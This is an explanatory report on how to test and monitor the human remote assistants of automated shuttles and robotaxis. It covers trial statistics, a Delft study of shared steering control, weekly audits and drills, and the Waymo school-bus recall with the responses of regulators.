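Laboratory tests of supervision tend to be short and to give operators many problems to handle. Colley and colleagues describe the results of their two-minute trials as what to expect from "alert and refreshed" operators, but an assistant six hours into a quiet shift is probably neither alert nor refreshed.

Volunteers in a trial differ from assistants at work in how often they meet a person, as well as in how tired they are. Suppose a dark shape at the edge of the picture is 20 times as likely to appear when a person is there as when nobody is. A volunteer who has met a person in half of the trials should put the odds that someone is there at 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. For an assistant who meets a person in one departure out of 10,000, the probability is only about 0.2 per cent. Both are reasoning correctly, but the volunteer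 has a much stronger reason to press stop.

Volunteers also know that someone is watching them. The NRC warns that participants may try to excel for that reason, or behave as they think the testers want, and that testers can influence them with small cues. A test may also lack the ordinary conflict between safety and productivity that arises, for example, when a bus stop is full of people waiting for the shuttle.

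To make the test more like real work, the company can have assistants handle recorded, routine requests for a whole shift and insert one dangerous request without warning. The assistants would agree beforehand to be tested on an unannounced day in the next three months. Anthropic's experiment with permission requests also used a dangerous command that came as a surprise. Airports run a similar test during daily screening by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

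The timing of the failure matters. The NRC wants the sample to include late shifts, heavy workloads and a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period. Some failures should also come without an alarm. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) argues that in partially automated cars, where the driver has to supervise all the time, such silent failures are probably more common than failures with a takeover request.

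### Simulators, test tracks and supervised service

Each setting can answer different questions about the shuttles:

| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How often assistants notice hazards that would be too dangerous to stage, and how this changes during a shift | Whether the real cameras, network and brakes behave like the simulated ones |
| Test track | Whether a stop order reaches the brakes in time, with dummies in place of people | How assistants perform after months of routine work |
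| Supervised service, with an employee on board who can stop the shuttle | How often shuttles ask for help on real streets, and how long the answers take | How assistants handle rare hazards, and how they behave without a colleague on board |

Supervised service is the most realistic of the three settings, but very few hazards arise in it. If a danger that requires a stop order arises once in 1,000 vehicle-hours, ten shuttles running 4,000 hours a year each would produce 40 cases a year, and collecting 300 would take seven and a half years. The company therefore needs the simulator to collect enough cases, and the other two settings to check that the simulator represents real operation accurately.

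### How many trials are enough

If assistants fail with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
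| 59 | 5.1% | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | just under 0.1% |

If assistants failed 5 per cent of the time, fewer than one in 20 tests of 59 trials would show no failures. So 59 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 support the claim that it is below 1 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their new keyhole operations had caused no deaths.

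Most studies of operators use much smaller samples than these. Colley and colleagues calculated that they needed 21 participants to detect a medium-sized difference between ways of guiding a car, and recruited 23. That sample is reasonable for choosing between interfaces, but even if all 23 people passed one trial each, the upper bound on their failure rate would still be 12 per cent.

A test with no failures is also hard to achieve. Assistants who fail only once in 1,000 cases would fail at least once in about a quarter of 299-trial tests. The company could plan a longer test that allows for failures. To support "below 1 per cent", it needs 473 trials if there is one failure and 628 if there are two.

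The upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose assistants missed 60 of 3,000 hazards with the old screen, a rate of 2 per cent with an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent. With a new screen, they have missed none of 59, and the upper bound is 5 per cent. A company that compared the bounds would keep the old screen only because it had tested that screen for longer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that trying to be conservative in this way may backfire when the bound is used in later calculations. It recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty.

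### Three hundred trials on ten people

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the company gave ten people 30 trials each to save money, the trials would not be independent, because one person's trials have a lot in common.

Suppose one assistant in ten misunderstands a symbol on the screen and misses the hazard every time, while the others never miss it. A random group of ten has a 35 per cent chance of including none who misunderstand it, in which case all 300 trials would show no failures. The company would then report a failure rate below 1 per cent when the true rate across the workforce is 10 per cent. With 300 different people doing one trial each, a result with no failures would be practically impossible.

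Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective number of trials = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

N is the total number of trials, m the number per person, and r the correlation between results from the same person. With N = 300, m = 30 and r = 0.1, the effective number of independent trials is about 77, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. If r is 1, the 300 trials are equivalent to ten independent ones. The company can't estimate r from a test with no failures, because everyone's results are the same, so it has to take r from earlier tests or assume an unfavourable value.

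If the ten people are the company's entire staff, differences between people matter less, because the test includes everyone who will do the job. The result doesn't apply to anyone the company hires later. The bound for each person is still 9.5 per cent, because each has had only 30 trials.

Repetition creates a second problem, which testing the whole staff doesn't solve. After the first inserted failure, people expect another. If only the first failure in a six-hour session counts as a surprise, 299 trials take nearly 1,800 hours of paid work. Scenes also repeat, and testing 300 people at one junction provides little evidence about how people would perform at others.

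### A driving study that combined behaviour and opinion

Response times and failure counts don't show whether people feel in control or accept responsibility. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured drivers' behaviour and asked for their opinions in the same experiment.

The participants were 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the oncoming lane. The driver could steer but not brake.

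The study compared haptic shared control with traded control. In the traded mode, the automation stopped steering when the driver pushed on the wheel harder than a small threshold. It gradually resumed steering once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

After some practice, each participant drove once manually and then four times in each mode, in random order. In all eight automated runs, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into their path without any alarm. Each run lasted about 103 seconds, so drivers faced eight failures in roughly 14 minutes. They had also been told that the automation might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene.

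The researchers recorded how quickly drivers reacted, how hard they pushed, how often they intervened, and how much they and the automation pushed against each other. They used time to collision to measure how close drivers came to hitting the motorcyclist. After every run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". At the end, they wrote about good and bad moments.

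Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, by 1.3 standard deviations. They also intervened more often, had a lower peak pushing force and kept a slightly longer time to collision. The two modes did not clearly differ in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other or in how smooth the car's path was. Some of the gap in reaction times and interventions may come from different definitions of when an intervention began. Under traded control, it began when the driver's push switched the automation off, but under shared control it began when the driver and the automation started pushing against each other.

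Drivers also rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust, although George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. In written answers, drivers liked gentle forces that matched their intentions but disliked resistance and having to readjust after abrupt changes of control.

The data confirmed only one of the 15 links that the researchers had predicted between drivers' behaviour and their opinions. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car followed a recorded line and had no understanding of its driver. Another link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, as drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control.

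George and colleagues doubt that drivers who felt in control had become complacent, because drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster under shared control. But their analysis adjusts for the mode, so complacency could still explain differences within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Chance is a third possible explanation, since 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce almost one false positive on average.

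George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The participants were few and similar, nobody could get hurt, and both modes were deliberately simple, without features such as audible warnings. None of the nine measures of behaviour is a count of collisions, so the study compares the two modes but doesn't establish how often drivers fail in either. Because participants were warned beforehand and every run included a failure, the study also can't show how they would react after a month without one.

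### When feeling and performance disagree

The shuttles fail the test if assistants feel in control but miss hazards. The assistants' confidence makes matters worse, because people who believe they are coping have little reason to ask for help or report a problem. The company should show the assistants their results, since they may not know they missed anything, and find out why they felt in control.

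High ratings can also come from the design alone. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood, so a manufacturer could improve its questionnaire results without giving drivers any more influence over the car.

In the reverse case, assistants stop every dangerous departure but still feel powerless. This is less urgent, but the company should investigate before it accepts the good result. The assistants may have noticed a problem the scenarios left out, such as a blind spot that no test covered, or they may be succeeding only with an effort they can't keep up for a whole shift. The company could add longer sessions or new scenes based on what they describe.

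Drivers in the Delft study felt highly responsible in both modes. The researchers think that telling drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them feel so, even if the system limited what they could do about a failure. A high responsibility rating can't justify blaming a driver, because it covers only the part of the tracing condition that concerns a person's awareness of responsibility, not their ability to act on it.

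### Breaking the chain on purpose

An assistant's stop order passes through a screen, a network, software and brakes, and each can fail while the others work. Testers should therefore time each part. They should also measure the total time from when a dummy becomes visible until the wheels stop, because the parts can affect each other. When the network is slow, the picture may also blur, and the assistant then takes longer to understand it. The NRC requires the simulator to reproduce the plant's delays for much the same reason.

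It also calls for situations designed to cause errors, to see whether people notice and recover. For the shuttle, testers could list two similar vehicles next to each other and check whether assistants who select the wrong one correct themselves in time.

Testing the shuttle's own protection against a wrong answer is simpler, because a tester at the desk can deliberately give one. Colley and colleagues left this problem and network delay out of their study. Their favourite method, choosing a path that the software suggests, depended on at least one suggestion being good.

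On a closed track with nobody on board, the testers could insert these faults:

| Inserted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The tester orders "proceed" with a dummy cyclist in the way | The shuttle refuses and shows the reason |
| The picture freezes but the connection stays up | The screen shows the picture's age, and the system rejects orders based on it |
| Every message arrives two seconds late | The shuttle detects the delay and doesn't set off |
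| The link breaks while the shuttle is approaching a level crossing | The shuttle stops before the crossing or clears it first |
| The link returns with an old "proceed" order still waiting | The shuttle discards the order |

The testers should then combine faults, for example by giving the wrong answer when the lens is wet and the sun is low.

### Pass marks and failed tests

The company has to set the pass criteria before the first trial, so that the results cannot influence them. The NRC expects applicants to specify the scenarios, measures and criteria in advance, and does not accept a plan to develop the method later. Each criterion needs a stated basis, such as an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system or expert judgement. The applicant must also decide which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. For the shuttles,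 missed and needless stops would determine whether the design passes, while ratings of workload and sense of control would help to explain the result.

The plan must also specify the number of trials and what happens after a failure. If assistants fail 1 per cent of the time, they have a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-trial test by luck. If the company may run the test three times and report only the best result, that chance rises to 14 per cent.

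Suppose assistants miss 12 of 300 hazards, nine of them in rain. The company could add a camera, keep the shuttles in the depot when it rains, or make them set off more gently. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², a shuttle reaches a person 4.5 metres ahead in 3 seconds. Halving the acceleration gives the assistant about 1.2 seconds more. The company shouldn't relax the three-second limit, remove the rainy trials or coach the assistants on the same scenes.

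Under the NRC's procedure, applicants must resolve every failure on a pass/fail measure before the regulator accepts the design. They must also consider whether each failure points to a wider problem and whether several small faults add up to a serious one. They then check the remedy, generally with the same kind of test that revealed the fault, and make sure it hasn't created new faults. The shuttle company would need new participants for the repeat test, because the original ones would already be looking out for someone in the rain.

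The company must also replace any lower estimate in the assurance case with the measured failure rate of 4 per cent. If no remedy brings the rate below 1 per cent, the company can no longer claim that level of reliability for the assistant's stop order. It must then show that the shuttle is safe enough with a weaker safeguard, or restrict the service to places where it is.

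## Checking that control holds in service

If the shuttles pass their tests, the regulator approves them on evidence about one version of the software, one route, one group of assistants and one workload. Within a year, engineers will probably have released new software, roadworks will have moved some stops, several of the tested assistants will have left, and the company may have increased the workload by adding twenty shuttles without hiring anyone.

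A software change can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the bus's side, is extended. Waymo's robotaxis had an older feature that kept them from blocking buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that predicted other road users' movements differently. Afterwards, some robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on past the stop arm, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An approval based on the earlier software could not have covered this behaviour.

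### What to record

The company needs records from which an outsider could reconstruct each request for help. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, is a useful model. In it, the regulator asks for the time of each request for remote help, video of the assistance, the software version, and a view of the vehicle's planned path next to the predicted movements of other road users. The regulator also asks how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.

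For the shuttles, the records could look like this:

| Record | What the company can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The request, with its time, place and software version | Whether a new release or a particular junction produces more requests |
| The picture on the assistant's screen, and its age | Whether a wrong answer came from a bad picture |
| The answer, who gave it, and how long they had been on shift | Whether people get worse when tired, or one person misreads a symbol |
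| The delay, divided into waiting, understanding and transmission | Whether to add staff, improve the screen or repair the network |
| What the shuttle did next | Whether it followed the answer or rejected it |
| What was really in the road | Whether the answer was right |

Finding out what was actually in the road takes the most work, because someone has to check later footage or another camera. If the company skips this step, it won't know how often its assistants' recorded answers were right.

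Each week, the company can use these records to calculate the share of wrong answers for each kind of question, the share of answers the shuttles reject, the number of needless stops, and the number of requests each assistant handles in an hour. It should track the longest 5 per cent of delays as well as the average.

### When assistants intervene less often

Interventions are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because it depends on both how often danger arises and how often people catch it. Suppose assistants stop departing shuttles 90 times in January and 45 times in June, over the same number of departures. The same log could reflect either fewer dangerous departures or worse supervision. If 100 departures were dangerous in January and 50 in June, the assistants caught nine in ten in both months, and the number they missed fell from 10 to 5. If 100 were dangerous in each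 month, the number they missed rose from 10 to 55.

To tell improvement from inattention, the company has to look at departures in which nobody intervened. Reviewers could watch a random sample of them and count the dangerous ones. They could also look for signs of missed hazards, such as a shuttle braking hard for someone just after setting off.

The number can also fall because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reports every year on how often safety drivers took control of test vehicles. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). But nearly half of those miles were driven with no safety driver to take over, according to a background paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee.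 A company that moved more of its testing to driverless cars would report fewer takeovers per mile even if its software had stayed the same.

### A weekly audit

A company that reviews a sample of answers also needs a rule for when a bad week is bad enough to act on. Suppose the assistants give 6,000 answers a week, and about 2 per cent are normally wrong. Reviewers check a random 300, so they should find about six errors. The chance of finding exactly k errors is

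C(300, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 300. Adding up the chances for 12 errors or more gives 1.9 per cent. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find at least 12, it can expect about one false alarm a year. A threshold of ten would produce about four.

The table gives the chance that the rule triggers a review in any one week if the true error rate has risen:

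| True error rate | Expected errors in 300 | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 2% |
| 3% | 9 | 19% |
| 4% | 12 | 54% |
| 6% | 18 | 95% |

If the error rate doubled, a review would almost certainly follow within a month. A rise to 3 per cent would trigger one after about five weeks on average. The company should keep 2 per cent as its reference until it has a good reason to change it, because if it recalculated the normal rate from recent weeks, a slow rise in errors would never look unusual.

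A week in which the reviewers find no errors or only one is also worth checking. The chance of such a week is about 1.7 per cent, so the reviewers may have become careless. They also need better information than the assistant had, or they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If errors share a cause, such as a dirty lens that spoils eight answers in one afternoon, the rule will trigger more often than the table suggests. A trigger caused by the lens would not really be a false alarm, because the review would find that the lens was dirty.

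A random sample of answers shows very little about how assistants handle the rarest and most dangerous questions. In the shuttle company's assurance case, a hazardous question arises once in 1,000 vehicle-hours, or about four times a week across the fleet. A sample of one answer in 20 would include such a question about once every five weeks. If assistants began to get half of these questions wrong, they would make about two more errors a week, and the overall error rate would rise from 2 per cent to about 2.03 per cent. The company should therefore review the answer to every hazardous question, which takes little time at four a week, and investigate each wrong answer.

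### Unannounced drills

After launch, the company can keep inserting recorded hazards into ordinary shifts without warning, as it did in its tests. The software has to prevent an answer given in a drill from reaching a real shuttle, and stop the drill if a real request arrives.

With ten assistants and two drills a month each, the company gets 60 results a quarter. If assistants have started to miss 10 per cent of hazards, about six of those results will be misses. The company could not detect a rise in the miss rate from 1 to 2 per cent, because the expected number of misses would change only from 0.6 to 1.2.

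The drills also change the performance they measure. Each of the ten assistants would otherwise see about 20 hazardous questions a year, and 24 drills more than double that number. Assistants will therefore expect hazards more, and will probably respond better than they would without drills. This is welcome as long as the drills continue, but if the company cancels them to save money, its old results will overstate how well assistants respond.

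Managers need drills as well. The company told its regulator how quickly it could stop all its shuttles, and the only convincing way to check this is to stop them all, unannounced, on a weekday when the head of operations is away. The relevant time ends when the last shuttle reaches a safe place, not when the order is sent.

### Approving changes

Some changes to a service are large enough that a regulator must review it again. Waymo wanted to carry passengers in more of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and in a new vehicle called the Ojai. The DMV approved the larger operating domain in November 2025, but Waymo also needed the state's public utilities commission to approve a new passenger safety plan, which it requested in *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission's staff sent Waymo their decision in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (Huneycutt, 2026).

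No regulator could spend nine months on every software release, so the company has to decide which evidence each change affects. It has to run new trials of people's answers when it introduces a new screen, run new tests of the fallback when it adds a street, and recalculate how long requests wait when it adds shuttles. It also has to test each new assistant.

Software changes are the hardest case because their effects are difficult to confine. If a team had tested only predictions after Waymo's August 2025 release, it might have found them better than before. To catch the fault in how the robotaxis treated school buses, it would have had to repeat the school bus scenarios, even though nobody had set out to change that behaviour. The shuttle company should therefore repeat a fixed set of dangerous scenarios after every release, try the release on a few shuttles first, and keep the previous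 version ready.

### The Austin school buses

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September 2025, when a robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. An internal safety committee ordered a repair on 30 October, and by 17 November every affected vehicle had it. During those eight weeks, Waymo's vehicles received 12 citations that the company linked to the fault. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering the 3,067 vehicles it had already repaired.

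Waymo robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January 2026, it had documented 23 incidents with cameras on its buses (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

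One of them took place at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty robotaxi coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

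The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were therefore ordinary traffic. The robotaxi had at first behaved better than the others, but the step meant to resolve its uncertainty produced the wrong answer.

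The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. This is how the evidence stands for each link in the chain of control:

| Link | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the bus | The robotaxi stopped and asked for help | Why its software was unsure about the signals |
| The assistant's information | The lights were flashing and the arms were out | What the assistant's screen showed, and how old the picture was |
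| The assistant's answer | The answer was "No", which was wrong | Whether the assistant misread the scene or the question, or was in a hurry |
| The connection | The question and the answer both arrived | How long each took |
| The check on the answer | The robotaxi drove on with the stop arms still out | Whether it compared the answer with its own cameras |

The assistant had the authority to answer, and the stationary car could have waited. The connection worked at least well enough to carry the messages. But the assistant gave the wrong answer, and whatever check the robotaxi made of it did not catch the error. Investigators have not yet established whether the assistant lacked information or misjudged good information, and Waymo would need a different remedy in each case.

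The wording of the question may have contributed, though nothing published confirms this. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. If the questions were separate, the robotaxi could detect when the assistant's answer conflicted with something its sensors showed clearly. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles prompted the robotaxi to ask. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that one led to the other.

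The fault behind the recall also differs from what happened in January, when a person told the car that there were no active signals. In the autumn, software moved the cars because it calculated that they were blocking the bus. Waymo's description of the repair doesn't mention remote assistance, so the repair could have worked and still not prevented the January incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the repair on 17 November 2025. The repair therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it may be much longer than the period before. For example, if there had been ten incidents in the two months before the repair and twelve in the ten months after, most would have come after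 the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by about three quarters.

Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. NHTSA's public summary withholds the total as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which the small blog Bot Mutiny based on a reading of the document.

Waymo has said that none of the incidents covered by the recall led to a collision, that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and that they safely meet thousands of school buses every week. In November it told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. Austin's buses have cameras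 for this, but other districts' buses may not.

### Who can suspend the service

On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running near its schools while pupils were getting on and off buses. Four days later, NHTSA's defects office asked by email whether Waymo had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district says Waymo refused.

The district had the best independent evidence, because its cameras recorded violations whether or not Waymo noticed them, but it had no authority over the robotaxis. Waymo could have suspended service for a few hours a day and chose not to. Replacing robotaxi trips with ordinary cars might not have made pupils safer, because human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Judging that would require the rate of violations per bus encounter for both robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked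 at figures on human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

California's DMV has the authority to restrict a service. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Three robotaxis had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective remedy. Waymo can still operate on other streets, which makes the ban easier to justify than a complete shutdown.

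This problem also followed a repair. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the earlier problem partly to software that prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of construction zones. In the school bus fault, the software similarly prioritized keeping out of a bus's way over remaining stopped. These similar faults give testers a reason to look for other situations in which one sensible rule overrides another, though they don't prove a common cause.

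After the November ban, Waymo also restricted its freeway driving in the rest of the country. The DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo made that decision itself.

The shuttle company should decide in advance who can suspend its service. Any assistant or manager on duty could be allowed to pause a route without proving that the danger is real. Restarting it should require evidence and the approval of someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of passengers. The company could also agree on triggers with outsiders. For example, it could agree to keep its shuttles away from a school on the route for the rest of the day if the school reports one dangerous pass.

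### What regulators can find out

NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a robotaxi in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's monitoring had already recorded at least one such incident.

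The agency learns of crashes much faster. When a robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). Companies reported 927 crashes in about a year under the federal order that requires these reports. Because the order covers crashes, a robotaxi that passes a loading school bus without touching anyone may never appear in the reports.

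NHTSA can demand far more once it has opened an investigation, but it first has to learn that there is something to investigate. In its letter to Waymo, the agency asked about the assistants' video, changes to their screens and the process for grounding the fleet, and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

California has started to close this gap. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour that didn't cause a crash. Companies must report miles driven, hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck, and their remote assistants must meet standards, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize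 Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A regulator can use miles driven and hard braking to calculate rates and notice when they change. These figures would not reveal an incident like the one on 12 January, in which the car stopped properly, sent a question and drove on smoothly. The notice from a police officer might reveal it, if an officer was there.

Outsiders still know much less than regulators. The companies have refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, and the public knows about the "No" from Novi only because federal investigators published it. Senator Markey's proposed AV Safety Data Act would make companies report their miles, unplanned stops and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2026). It wouldn't cover requests for help or the answers to them, so even if it passed, nobody outside the companies and their regulators could calculate how often a remote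 assistant is wrong.
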